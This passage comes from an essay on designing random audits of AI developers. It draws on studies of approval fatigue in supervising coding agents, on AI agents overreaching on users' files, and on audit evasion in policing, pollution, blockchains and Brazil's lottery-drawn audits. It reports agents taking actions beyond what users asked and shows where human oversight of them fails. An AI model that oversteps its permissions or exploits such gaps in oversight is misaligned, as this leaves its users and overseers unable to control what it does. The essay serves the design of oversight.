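This decline may be smaller in audits. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of the misses disappear if they can correct a hasty answer. Auditors who spend three days on site have time to recheck their work. But even a modest decline would matter in the running example. If audits went from catching 90% of violations to catching 70%, a 10% audit rate would give a 7% chance of detection, which is below the 8% deterrence threshold.

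People who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, face a similar job. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to program with its coding agent. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

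Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check that replaces human approval, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. The testers also did badly from the beginning, so fatigue explains only part of the result. Anthropic's data on ordinary users are more encouraging, because those users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. An auditor might likewise get more from a few substantial reviews than from many small sign-offs.

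Other research supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. Programmers interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing their agents' actions because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Repeated approval may reflect habit rather than growing trust, according to the study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have told the US government that such fatigue is a core weakness of human oversight.

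Fatigue can't be the only cause, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Overreach was common and the session was short, but people who approved each action separately still let through about 40% of the overreaching actions.

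Another group in the experiment could set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent acted. This group let through about 60% of the overreaching actions, mostly by approving them when asked. Yan calls this a gap between preference and commitment. An auditor that promises random visits but keeps the right to review each one on the day is also putting off the decision.

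### When the money moves elsewhere

In practice, it is hard to tell whether an overseer cuts back its checks out of trust or to save money. In the early 2000s, according to Wagner and Knoepfle, the US Federal Aviation Administration began relying more on aircraft makers to certify their own planes, partly to save money. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a congressional investigation largely blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA." The disaster cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than the company could have saved by rushing the design. This one case can't show whether the agency would have kept its own checks with a larger budget.

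Funding can also disappear when audits do find something. Members of the US Congress, for example, stopped funding the Federal Election Commission's random audits of their own campaigns.

A moderate budget cut can end deterrence. The auditor in the example needs about 31 audits a year for its 10% rate and 25 to stay at the 8% threshold, below which the developers would gain by breaking the rules. If its funder cut the budget by 40%, the auditor could afford only 19 audits, a rate of 6%.

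### What silence tells the developer

A developer that goes without audits may suspect that its auditor is short of staff, even without a budget announcement. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a company that doesn't know whether its inspector is functioning or constrained. A functioning inspector can raise its audit rate by trying harder, while a constrained one audits at a low fixed rate however willing it is. Each period without an audit makes the company more confident that its inspector is constrained.

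Suppose an auditor has promised a 10% chance of an audit each week, but the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the auditor is constrained and can manage only 2%. The developer's odds that the auditor is constrained start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. A week without an audit has a 98% chance if the auditor is constrained and a 90% chance if it isn't, so each such week multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.90. After 26 weeks without an audit, the odds are about 2.29, a probability of about 70%.

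| Weeks without an audit | Developer's belief that the auditor is constrained | Audit rate the developer expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 26% | 7.9% |
| 13 | 43% | 6.6% |
| 26 | 70% | 4.4% |
| 52 | 95% | 2.4% |

The expected rate falls below the 8% threshold after only four weeks without a visit, and an honest auditor goes four weeks without visiting a given developer about two times in three. A visit after 26 silent weeks would reduce the belief that the auditor is dishonest to 31%, but the expected rate would be 7.5%, still below the threshold.

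Lukyanov calls the result a capacity trap. A functioning inspector is trying as hard as it can, but the company can't see the effort, so it breaks the rules. Clean audits counter the trap by showing that the inspector can carry out audits. Unlike silence, they also make it more plausible that the company is honest.

The four-week figure assumes a developer that considers only this week's gain and penalty. In Lukyanov's model, detection ends the relationship, so a company that values its future may keep complying much longer. In one of his examples, with different audit rates, the proof guarantees violations after 61 missed audits in a row if the players value the next period half as much as the present one, and after 575 if they value it 90% as much. Violations could begin sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that they are likely to.

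When proofs of the draw are published, the developer can't infer the auditor's capacity from a lack of visits. If the proofs show that the draw didn't select Developer E in any of the 26 weeks, neither kind of auditor would have visited, so the odds stay at 0.25 and the expected rate at 8.4%. Lukyanov makes the general point that a lack of visits gives no information about capacity when both types of inspector audit at the same fixed rate. With a public rule, the draw's rate is 10% whatever the auditor's budget.

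Evidence about the auditor's capacity comes instead from what happens after the draw selects a developer. An auditor that can sustain a rate of only 2% would make about one in five of the selected visits. If the draw selects E and inspectors arrive, E's estimate of the probability that the auditor is constrained drops from 20% to about 5%. If nobody comes, E knows that the auditor has broken its promise. The draw selects at least one of the six developers in 47% of weeks, so they could all learn about the auditor's capacity quickly if it also published which visits it had made.

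### The drug-testing rule for truck drivers

The proofs still leave the auditor free to choose a lower rate for next year. The US rule on random drug testing of truck drivers limits this kind of freedom. Each year, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) sets the minimum number of random tests employers must carry out, as a share of driver positions. Under the regulation, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Random testing* (2026), the standard rate is 50%. FMCSA may lower it to 25% if fewer than 1% of random tests across the industry are positive in each of two consecutive years, but it must restore the 50% rate if the share reaches 1% in any one year.

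The tests must be unannounced and spread over the year, and every driver, including those already tested, must have an equal chance at each selection. If an employer draws monthly, about 60% of its drivers go a year without a test at the 50% rate, and about 78% do at the 25% rate.

| Year | Positive random drug tests | Minimum testing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.9% | 50% |
| 2012 | 0.6% | 50% |
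| 2013 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 2016 | 0.7% | 25% |
| 2017 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 2018 | 1.0% | 25% |

FMCSA could have lowered the rate after two years below 1% but waited for a third year to be sure of the data. FMCSA (2015) then announced the cut to 25% for 2016 and estimated that it would save the industry $50 million a year. FMCSA's *Annual Random Controlled Substances Testing Percentage Rate for Calendar Year 2020* (2019) doubled the rate to 50% because of the 2018 result. The increase raised the number of tests from about 1.05 million to 2.1 million a year, at an extra cost of $50 million to $70 million.

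The rate for truck drivers is still 50% in 2026. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Random Testing Rates* listed it at 50% for 2025, and the department's *2026 DOT Random Testing Rates Notice* (2026) changed only the alcohol-testing rate for railway mechanics.

The rise in positive tests after the 2016 cut would be expected if random tests deter drug use, but there was no comparison group, and drug use may have been rising anyway. Similarly, for public transport, the Federal Transit Administration cut its testing rate to 25% in 2007 and went back to 50% for 2019, after more than 1% of the 2017 tests were positive (FTA, 2021).

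The rule makes it harder to lower the rate than to raise it. The U.S. Department of Transportation cited safety as the reason for the same imbalance in its alcohol-testing rule. The drug-testing rule also leaves little to argue about when the trigger is reached. The 2018 figure was an estimate with a range of 0.9% to 1.1%, so the true share may have been below 1%, but FMCSA raised the rate anyway. The increase was slow, however, and employers could keep testing at 25% throughout 2019.

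Two features make the rule easier to sustain than a similar one for AI. Employers pay for the tests, so FMCSA saves little by lowering the testing rate. The trigger also depends on the whole industry, so no driver can earn a lower testing rate by staying clean. The 2018 estimate drew on companies with about 300,000 drivers, whereas with six AI developers and 31 audits a year, a single violation would put the violation rate at 3%, and the auditor would need nearly ten clean years to be confident that it was below 1%.

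An auditor of AI developers could still borrow the structure. It might start with a 20% audit rate, with the option to drop to 10% after two clean years, and promise to return to 20% for all six developers after any confirmed violation. Two clean years at 20% would produce about 125 clean audits, enough to infer a violation rate below about 2.4%. The reduced audit rate would have to stay above the deterrence threshold, because the clean years can't show what would happen below it.

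### Factories and mines

Factories have long used similar rules to decide how many items to check from each batch. Under the US military standard MIL-STD-105 and its civilian successors, an inspector switches to stricter criteria if two out of five consecutive batches fail, and back to normal after five in a row pass. If ten in a row pass and production is steady, the inspector may check fewer items, for example 50 instead of 125, but returns to the normal sample size after one batch fails.

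These rules suit a machine that doesn't know it is being checked. A developer that knew its rate would fall from 10% to 5% after ten clean audits could comply for about two years, then commit a violation every week until it was caught. On average it would gain 38 and lose 23 before the rate went back up, and then it could start again. Tying the rate to the record of all six developers makes this harder, but six companies that understand the rule could still all comply until the rate is cut and then start violating.

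American law sets how often mines are inspected without regard to their safety records. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 requires inspectors to examine every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, without advance notice. Mines that release a lot of methane get extra spot inspections at irregular intervals, as often as every five working days for the gassiest. These extra visits depend on a physical danger that remains however well the operator has behaved. An AI law could tie the audit rate to what a developer's systems can do, so that a more capable model would bring more audits even after years of good results.

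A statute is harder to change than an agency's policy, but it doesn't guarantee that inspections happen. In 2007 the Labor Department's inspector general reported that the mine-safety agency had missed some of the underground coal inspections the law required because it lacked resources and management attention.

### Protected money and separate duties

A funder can protect the audits by committing the money before it knows what they will find. Developers could pay a fixed levy into a multi-year fund that the auditor can spend only on randomly drawn visits. Congress did something similar when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies. The board gets its money from fees on companies and brokers rather than from yearly votes in Congress, although the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its budget.

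Guaranteeing a minimum capacity also helps. Lukyanov compares inspectorates with the same average audit rate but different gaps between their rates when constrained and when functioning. In the running example, a 20% chance of a 2% rate and an 80% chance of 10% average 8.4%, as do a 20% chance of 6% and an 80% chance of 9%. After 26 silent weeks without published proofs, a developer would expect a rate of 4.4% in the first case and 7.9% in the second. A reserve that keeps the auditor working through a bad year may therefore be worth a slightly lower rate in good ones.

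Another safeguard is to have one body schedule the audits and another carry them out. Wagner and Knoepfle give the example of German bank supervision. Depending on the bank's size, either the European Central Bank or BaFin, the German financial regulator, schedules the audits, and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, carries them out. The body that schedules an audit doesn't bear its cost, so it has less reason to cancel it.

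Handing the whole job to an independent agency wouldn't have this effect, because the agency would face the same temptation to skip visits. Wagner and Knoepfle also doubt that paying the auditor for each visit would work unless the payment matches the visit's true cost. The auditor would still gain by skipping visits if the payment is too low, and by making too many if it is too high.

For the six developers, one body could hold the secret key and order each week's visits, while another sent the inspectors and reported back. The first body would publish its orders a week later, alongside the second body's list of completed visits. California already separates the draw from the audits. The inspecting body might still skimp on its visits, since it pays for them and someone else made the promise.

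### What happens to an auditor that breaks its promise?

If a published proof shows that Developer E was due a visit and there is no report of one, that is good evidence of a breach. This also partly answers Ahmadzadeh's objection that courts can hardly enforce promises involving chance, because the court would only have to decide whether a particular visit took place.

A small penalty is enough if the auditor only wants to save effort. In the running example, skipping a visit saves the auditor 1. If outsiders notice half of all skipped visits, a penalty of more than 2 for each proven skip removes the gain. Deterring corruption takes a larger penalty. A developer guaranteed a year without audits could gain 104 by breaking the rules every week, and the auditor would have to skip about five visits to provide that guarantee. The developer could offer up to 20 per skipped visit, so even if every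 skipped visit were detected, the penalty would have to exceed about 21, close to what the developer loses when an audit catches it.

The penalty depends on the type of auditor. A private firm can forfeit its fee or lose its license. An internal team could be required to report every missed visit to the company's board and to the regulator, though the board may have wanted the visit canceled. A regulator is harder to punish, since a fine would come out of public money and might leave less for audits. American courts can order a federal agency to take a specific action that the law requires, but they seldom tell it how to use its discretion. A law is therefore easier to enforce if it is worded so that the regulator "shall" make every drawn visit, rather than "may". Someone other than the developer would also need the right to sue, because a developer that escaped an audit has no reason to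 challenge the omission.

Whatever the penalty, somebody should still make the missed visit. A backup auditor could do it on an undisclosed day within the next few weeks and charge the first auditor for the cost, which would also cancel what the first auditor saved by skipping it. If a genuine emergency caused the absence, the same procedure could apply without a fine. Removing the auditor after one missed visit would be riskier, because the six developers might then face no audits until a replacement was ready.

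## How can anyone tell that the audits were real?

An auditor can also appear to keep its promise by reporting checks it never made. Police in Australia and Ireland did this with roadside breath tests, which work much like random audits because every driver has some chance of being tested.

### Breath tests that nobody took

In September 2017 the Transport Accident Commission, which helped fund breath testing in the Australian state of Victoria, received an anonymous complaint that tests were being faked. Victoria Police's *Taskforce Deliver 2018* (2018) confirmed that the practice was widespread and that experienced officers had taught it to recruits. Officers tested themselves instead of drivers, or manipulated the device until it registered a test.

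Analysts searched 17.7 million test records for runs of ten or more tests at most 30 seconds apart. They flagged 258,509 tests, about 1.5% of the total. Field trials later showed that this pattern didn't prove a test was fake. The inquiry concluded that nobody could establish the true number of fake tests, which might be much lower.

The inquiry found no officer who had gained personally. It mainly blamed numerical targets that many officers considered meaningless and impossible to meet. Another target was for 99.5% of tests to be negative, so a force that caught more drunk drivers would miss it. Some officers therefore carried out real tests where they were unlikely to catch anyone. After the scandal broke, about A$4 million of the force's funding was suspended, according to SBS's *Victoria Police stripped of $4m in funding after breath test scandal*.

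The gap in Ireland was much larger. Crowe Horwath's *Review of Matters Related to Mandatory Intoxicant Testing* (2017) compared the 3,498,400 checkpoint tests that police had recorded since 2009 with the testing devices' own counters, which showed only 2,040,179. The counters also included tests done away from checkpoints, so the true gap may have been about 400,000 tests larger.

Some of the excess came from guesswork and a confusing form, but some officers invented whole checkpoints. Managers authorized more checkpoints than patrols could run. One manager told the reviewers, "I schedule 10 checkpoints in the hope that 3 might get done". Patrols felt pressure to report every scheduled checkpoint, and the computer system rejected any checkpoint with zero tests. The Policing Authority (2017), which oversees the Irish police, added that officers didn't expect anyone to check their figures.

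The Irish police received an anonymous allegation in April 2014. They failed to identify who made it and said in January 2015 that they could not take the matter further. An internal audit of one region found a 17% gap in November 2015, but the national gap became public only in March 2017, after police obtained counter readings from the agency that calibrates the devices.

The counters exposed Ireland's invented numbers, but they wouldn't have exposed Victoria's fake tests, because the devices registered those too. Similarly, a developer's door logs could show that an auditor's inspectors never came, but not that they opened the files without reading them.

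More detailed records help only if someone analyzes them. New Zealand's devices log their location and the officer's identity, but police there discovered fake tests only after building an algorithm to examine the data in August 2025. According to RNZ's *'There was no pressure'* (2025), they found 30,961 false or erroneous tests among 5.3 million. The police denied that targets were to blame, since they had beaten the national target by about 900,000 genuine tests.

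### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that repeat checks can make auditors more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The factories chose these auditors and paid them, on average, much less than it cost to take and analyze the samples, so many auditors evidently hadn't taken them all.

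For a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the rate but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
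- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better firms. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut the most. By contrast, doubling random inspections in the same state had achieved little.

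The experiment can't show how much the repeat checks contributed, because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat checks.

A second auditor could repeat 20% of the audits of the six AI developers, which is about six audits a year. If the first auditor faked five visits, the second would have a 67% chance of repeating at least one of them. Faking a visit saves the first auditor at most 1 in the running example, so a penalty above 5 for each proven fake would make faking unprofitable. This assumes that the second auditor recognizes a fake when it repeats one.

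That last condition is hard to meet when developers comply. Gujarat's auditors had to report pollution levels, which are difficult to guess. But an auditor that writes "no violation found" without opening a file will agree with every repeat audit as long as there are no violations.

### Why check if nobody cheats?

Blockchain designers call this the *verifier's dilemma*. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. To save work, some systems accept a result that one computer posts and give the others about a week to challenge it. One honest checker is enough to stop a false result. But checkers typically earn nothing for their continuing work while every result is correct (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, *One Node, Two Roles*, 2026).

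The problem has the same structure as the inspection game. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves that no payment scheme can have a stable outcome in which both sides are always honest without some extra test of the checkers. The problem gets worse as behavior improves. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) found that the incentive to skip checks grows as invalid transactions become rarer, and suggested that designers make sure some transactions are invalid.

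*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes TrueBit, an earlier system designed to give checkers a reason to look for errors. Teutsch and Reitwießner reasoned that checkers paid for every check have no reason to do it properly, and that paying them for every error found works only if they expect errors. TrueBit therefore makes the computer doing the work submit a wrong answer in about one task in a thousand, and offers a jackpot for catching it. The jackpot has to be more than 1,000 times the cost of a check to make checking worthwhile.

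At that rate, an auditor making 31 visits a year would encounter a planted violation about once every 32 years, so audits need far more planted violations.

### Fake bombs and planted violations

Airports have long tested screeners with fake threats. Software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4%, and records whether the screener spots it. The screener gets immediate feedback. The fakes also make targets less rare, which should help screeners notice real ones.

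In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. They compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who spotted more fake images were also more likely to catch the real items. A rough comparison between screeners required about 100 images each, and the minimum reliability recommended when scores have consequences for individuals required a little over 200 on average.

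Suppose someone plants five violations a year in the records that the auditor of the six developers has to examine. If the auditor examines only half of its cases, chosen without knowing where the plants are, it has a 1/2 chance of finding each one and a (1/2)^5 chance, about 3%, of finding all five.

| Share of cases the auditor examines | Finds all of 5 plants | Finds all of 10 | Finds all of 20 |
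|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | Almost never |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

Five plants are therefore enough to expose gross neglect but not an auditor that skips one case in ten. The table also assumes that the auditor finds every plant in the cases it examines. A careful auditor that catches 90% of plants would find all five only 59% of the time, so one miss is weak evidence that the auditor skipped a case.

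The share of plants the auditor finds also estimates *d*, the chance that an audit catches a violation. The 10% audit rate deters violations only if *d* is above 80%. If the auditor finds 17 of 20 plants, *d* could be from about 62% to 97%. Finding 90 of 100 would narrow the range to about 82% to 95%, but using 100 plants would take a year at about three per visit.

### Answers that require the work

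An overseer can ask for an answer that the checker can find only by doing the work, rather than plant an error. *SEDULity* (2025), a design for checking machine-learning computations, gives each stage of the work a hidden flag. A checker can find the flag and earn a bonus by rerunning the stage, but not by merely reporting "pass". *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) analyzes a scheme that randomly requires checkers to post their own results, so that they can earn rewards without catching anyone.

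An auditor might similarly have to report how often a developer's staff changed the logging settings that week. This requires no fake violation, and the overseer can ask a different question on each visit. But a script could count the changes without anyone considering whether the changes were legitimate.

Checkers can also share answers. To deter copying, *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposed replacing planted errors with a proof that mixes each checker's private secret into snapshots of its calculation. One operator could still do the calculation once and register as many checkers. For Arbitrum One, a widely used blockchain system, Anchuri and colleagues estimated that rewards that don't shrink as checkers join would support at most two independent operators. Making each proof cover 16 times as much data would raise the limit to 29, because each extra registration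 would cost more.

Audit firms could do the same by buying their notes from one subcontractor. Hiring two firms provides a second check only if both do the work themselves.

### What an audit record should contain

A second auditor can repeat an audit only if the first auditor keeps a detailed enough record. For a visit to an AI developer, that record could include the following.

| In the record | What the second auditor can check |
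|---|---|
| The proof from the draw and the planned scope | Whether the visit covered what it should have |
| The inspectors' names, with times of arrival and departure | Whether the times match the developer's door logs |
| Copies or hashes of every file received | Whether both auditors are reading the same files |
| The random number that selected files for close reading | Whether the first auditor avoided difficult files |
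| Each test, the software version and the raw result | Whether the same test gives the same result |
| Refusals, doubts and unfinished work | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence |

The Irish form shows what to avoid. Officers had to enter how many vehicles had passed through a checkpoint, which they could hardly count while testing drivers. This encouraged them to treat estimates as acceptable. They also had to enter how many vehicles they had "stopped and controlled", a term whose definition eventually appeared on page 829 of a 913-page guide. Until April 2016 the system had no option for marking a checkpoint as canceled. An auditor needs an easy way to record an unfinished visit, or it will be tempted to report the visit as complete.

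The auditor should seal its whole record before anyone randomly selects which audits to repeat. If the auditor learned the selection first, it could audit those files carefully and invent the rest. *VeriLLM* (2025) uses the same order to check the output of AI models. The system first commits to its results, and checkers then open a random sample.

Sealing also limits when the auditor could have written the record. If a beacon number published that morning selects the files for close reading, the auditor can't prepare the results beforehand without preparing them for every file. Publishing a hash of the record that evening prevents the auditor from improving the results later. The second auditor can read the record confidentially, while the public sees only the hash.

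Sealing a record doesn't make it true, and a faked breath test could be recorded with an accurate time. But accurate times gave the analysts in Victoria a pattern to look for. Similarly, if an auditor closed 40 files in 20 minutes, the second auditor would know to check those files first.

### Where planted violations fall short

An auditor may recognize the planted cases. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports that about one fake image in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The researchers tested 83 screeners and estimated that the effect was small, with the airport's miss rate rising from 11.7% to 12.8% if the badly aligned images were removed. Auditors may also recognize images they have seen before. Scores at the airport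 that Buser and colleagues studied rose over four years, and they couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at spotting threats or had learned to recognize the images.

Planted log entries would need matching traces in other records, and few people should know where the planted entries are. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of forced errors TrueBit's "Achilles' heel", because a large prize encourages checkers to look for leaks instead of checking every task. The developer shouldn't know the locations either, since it may prefer an inattentive auditor or might pass them on to a lenient one.

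Another difficulty is that if the developer publishes a hash of its sealed logs before the audit, the auditor can tell when someone has added a fake entry to its copy, because the hashes won't match. A separate body could check the original logs against the hash and withhold it until the auditor has filed its findings, but only if the developer sends the hash to that body privately instead of publishing it.

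Violations planted to test an auditor should go into copies of the material being audited, because real violations could do harm. Airport software, for example, adds a bomb to the image of a bag rather than to the bag itself, and the screener then has to examine the image again without it. Switching off a developer's logging to see whether the auditor notices would create the gap that the rule is meant to prevent. Whoever plants the violations should also seal a list of them beforehand, so that a developer caught in a real violation can't claim it was a test.

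A perfect score shows only that the auditor catches the kinds of violation someone thought to plant. Screeners caught 79% of the real items in covert tests, a lower share than they caught of the fake images, and the images don't test bag searches or pat-downs. If every planted violation is of a familiar kind, an AI auditor that can detect only those kinds will find them all and still miss every unfamiliar real violation. Whoever plants the violations therefore needs to keep inventing new kinds, preferably with help from people who didn't design the audit.

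## What happened when tax, spending and customs checks were drawn by lot?

For twelve years Brazil used its national lottery machines to choose which local governments to audit, and showed the results on television. Economists have since used those draws to measure the audits' effects. Tax and customs agencies have also chosen checks by lot, usually with less ceremony, and the selection in at least one port was less honest.

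### Brazil's televised draws

Brazilian municipalities spend large sums of federal money on schools, clinics and public works, but until 2003 few mayors had reason to expect a full audit. That year the new Office of the Comptroller General (CGU) began choosing municipalities to audit by lot. Seabra (2024), in *Como a auditoria governamental pode reduzir a corrupção?*, recounts that the vice-president and the head of the supreme court attended the first draw and the president attended the second. The state bank that runs the national lottery carried out the draws, and an auditor from a private firm supervised them.

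A typical round selected 60 municipalities, spread across the states. Within days CGU sent a team of 10 to 15 auditors to each one for a week or two. They went through several years of accounts, checked that the buildings on the invoices existed and asked residents about local services. CGU then published the reports online and sent them to prosecutors. By February 2015 it had held 40 lotteries and audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once.

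Anyone could therefore see that the draw was fair and look up the report to confirm that an audit had taken place. But CGU never promised a rate. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) reports that the average chance of selection in any one lottery was 1.3%. The number of lotteries varied with the federal budget, from one to seven a year, so the yearly chance ranged from 1.3% to about 9%. Mayors learned how many municipalities CGU would draw from their state only just before each lottery.

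Because the draws were repeated, some of the municipalities audited in a given period had, by chance, been audited in an earlier round, while others had not. Avis and colleagues compared the two groups and found about 8% less corruption in the municipalities with an earlier audit, measured by the number of irregularities that CGU's auditors classed as moderate or severe. An earlier audit also raised the chance of a police crackdown or a conviction by 20%.

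A past audit may have had this effect because mayors didn't know the audit rate, and could reasonably take being picked as a sign that audits were more common than they had seemed. A mayor who already knew the rate would have learned nothing about it from an audit. Evidence from neighboring municipalities fits this explanation. Where local media could report the news, each additional audited neighbor reduced a municipality's own corruption by 7.5%. If CGU had published a fixed rate and kept to it, mayors could have known their risk from the beginning, and much of this learning would have been unnecessary.

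Using a model of mayors' behavior fitted to the data, Avis and colleagues also estimated that 72% of the reduction came from fear of legal consequences rather than of losing elections. In the model's simulations, raising the audit rate by a tenth (from 10% to 11%, for example) cuts corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and by 9.3% among second-term mayors, who cannot run again. These figures depend on the model, but they suggest that mayors respond to the audit rate as well as to being audited.

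Officials lower down seem to have responded less. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that among municipal bureaucrats only management practices improved after the same audits, and only for four years in highly corrupt municipalities. They call this surprising, because the audits were good at removing corrupt politicians from office and the bureaucrats also faced potentially severe penalties. An audit of an AI developer might likewise worry its chief executive more than the engineers who decide what to log.

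### A higher rate, announced by letter

The comparison between past and first-time audits shows the effect of a past audit. Zamboni and Litschig (2018) tested the effect of the audit rate itself in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*. They worked with CGU to give some municipalities a higher audit rate than others and to tell those municipalities about it.

On May 12, 2009, CGU publicly drew 120 municipalities for a special group. It announced that it would audit 30 of them a year later, and wrote to each mayor to make sure they knew. Each municipality in the group therefore had a 25% chance of an audit, compared with about 5% for the roughly 5,400 others. In May 2010 CGU drew the 30, along with 30 from the rest of the country. The researchers also used 60 ordinary municipalities that CGU had drawn two months earlier.

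The effects differed sharply from one kind of spending to another.

| What the auditors measured | Audit rate of about 5% | Audit rate of about 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing | 18% | About 8% |
| Share of purchases with evidence of corruption | 32% | About 17% |
| Households visited by health workers less than monthly, as required | 50% | About 50% |
| Households receiving the wrong cash benefit for their income | 14% | About 14% |

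In purchasing, the higher audit rate cut corruption by around half. Most of the reduction came from purchases where officials could restrict who bid. Open auctions had less corruption to begin with, and the higher rate made no clear difference to them.

Health care had plenty of room to improve. About 63% of households said that their clinic was not usually open during its required hours, and 22% had been unable to see a doctor there when they needed one. Yet a fivefold increase in the audit rate had no detectable effect on any of the eight measures the researchers examined. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect on monthly visits could have been as large as 21 percentage points in either direction.

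Zamboni and Litschig offer two reasons. A purchasing official convicted of fraud can go to prison, while a health worker who stays at home risks only losing the job. Purchasing also leaves a paper trail, because the law requires officials to document each step. But if a resident says the clinic was closed and the staff say it was open, an auditor who arrives months later can't tell who is right. In the rate formula for the six AI developers, this corresponds to a very low *d*, the chance that an audit catches the violation, and multiplying the audit rate by five has little effect when *d* is that low.

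Cash benefits had little fraud for audits to deter. Neighbors and local officials can see how many children a family has, which probably discourages false claims even without audits.

The same distinction applies to AI. A rule that a developer must keep unaltered logs resembles the rules on purchasing, because the evidence is either there or missing, whereas a rule that staff must take safety concerns seriously is more like the clinic's opening hours. A 10% audit rate could deter violations of the first rule without improving compliance with the second.

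CGU exempted the 120 municipalities from its ordinary lotteries until May 2010, so their mayors knew they had a year without visits. This would have ruined many other inspection schemes, but the threat still worked here because the auditors would read that year's accounts when they came.

The study has weaknesses. Officials may have hidden corruption better rather than reduced it, although the researchers also found a drop when they counted only irregularities that are hard to hide. Corruption could also have moved to money that CGU doesn't audit, or to later years. The researchers looked for shifts in spending and federal transfers and found none, but they had no audits of the other money. The 18% figure also counts the whole amount under inspection whenever auditors found one corrupt irregularity. When the researchers used only the sums that auditors reported, the relative drop was similar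 but no longer statistically significant.

The extra audits probably still paid for themselves. Raising the rate took 24 more audits at about $50,000 each, or $1.2 million in total. Zamboni and Litschig estimate that the money involved in corruption fell by $60 million, so the programme would have saved $6 million even if officials had wasted or stolen only a tenth of that sum.

But the experiment lasted one year, and Zamboni and Litschig caution that officials might adapt to a permanently higher rate. They describe a study in India by the economists Abhijit Banerjee, Rachel Glennerster and Esther Duflo, in which a non-profit organization checked whether nurses were present at randomly selected public clinics. Absence fell at first, but after 18 months the checks had no effect. Although the random selection was sound, the checks failed because the programme's own administrators, who were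 responsible for acting on the results, had undermined them.

Even a guaranteed audit has a limited effect. Zamboni and Litschig describe an experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken that raised the chance of a government audit of village road projects in Indonesia from 4% to 100%. Missing spending fell by eight percentage points from a level that Avis and colleagues put at 24% of the reported total, so about two-thirds of the losses remained even though the villages knew an auditor would come.

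### Lawsuits, budgets and a risk score

Brazil's politicians attacked the lotteries early on. Municipalities and their associations sued, arguing that CGU had no authority to audit them and was choosing its targets for partisan reasons. By 2007 seven cases had reached the Superior Court of Justice, and CGU won all of them, according to Seabra. One political party asked the Federal Court of Accounts, which audits on behalf of Congress, to investigate whether the draws were biased. The court ran several statistical tests and found no political bias.

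The public draw seems to have worked, because it is difficult to convince a judge that the government singled out a town when the national lottery's machine drew its name on television. Seabra, who works for CGU, gives much of the credit to the public's trust in the lottery.

Seabra reports that CGU held fewer rounds over the years, mainly because of their cost, even though the draws were conducted openly. This broke no promise, since CGU had never said how many rounds it would hold.

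In August 2015 the agency replaced the programme. A ministerial order, CGU's *Portaria nº 2.008, de 7 de agosto de 2015* (2015), allowed it to select municipalities either by public lottery or with a "vulnerability matrix", a score based on economic development, transparency and the amount of money involved. CGU would decide before each cycle which method to use and how many municipalities to audit. According to Oliveira's *Atuação anticorrupção e avaliação de políticas públicas* (2021), CGU then alternated between lotteries, the matrix and a census. The new programme's fifth cycle ran from 2016 to 2018 (*Políticas educacionais e o Programa de Fiscalização em Entes Federativos*, 2021).

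The lotteries that remained were easier to check than the televised ones. CGU's *Portaria nº 940, de 25 de maio de 2016* (2016) set out the method for choosing 70 municipalities a week before the results:

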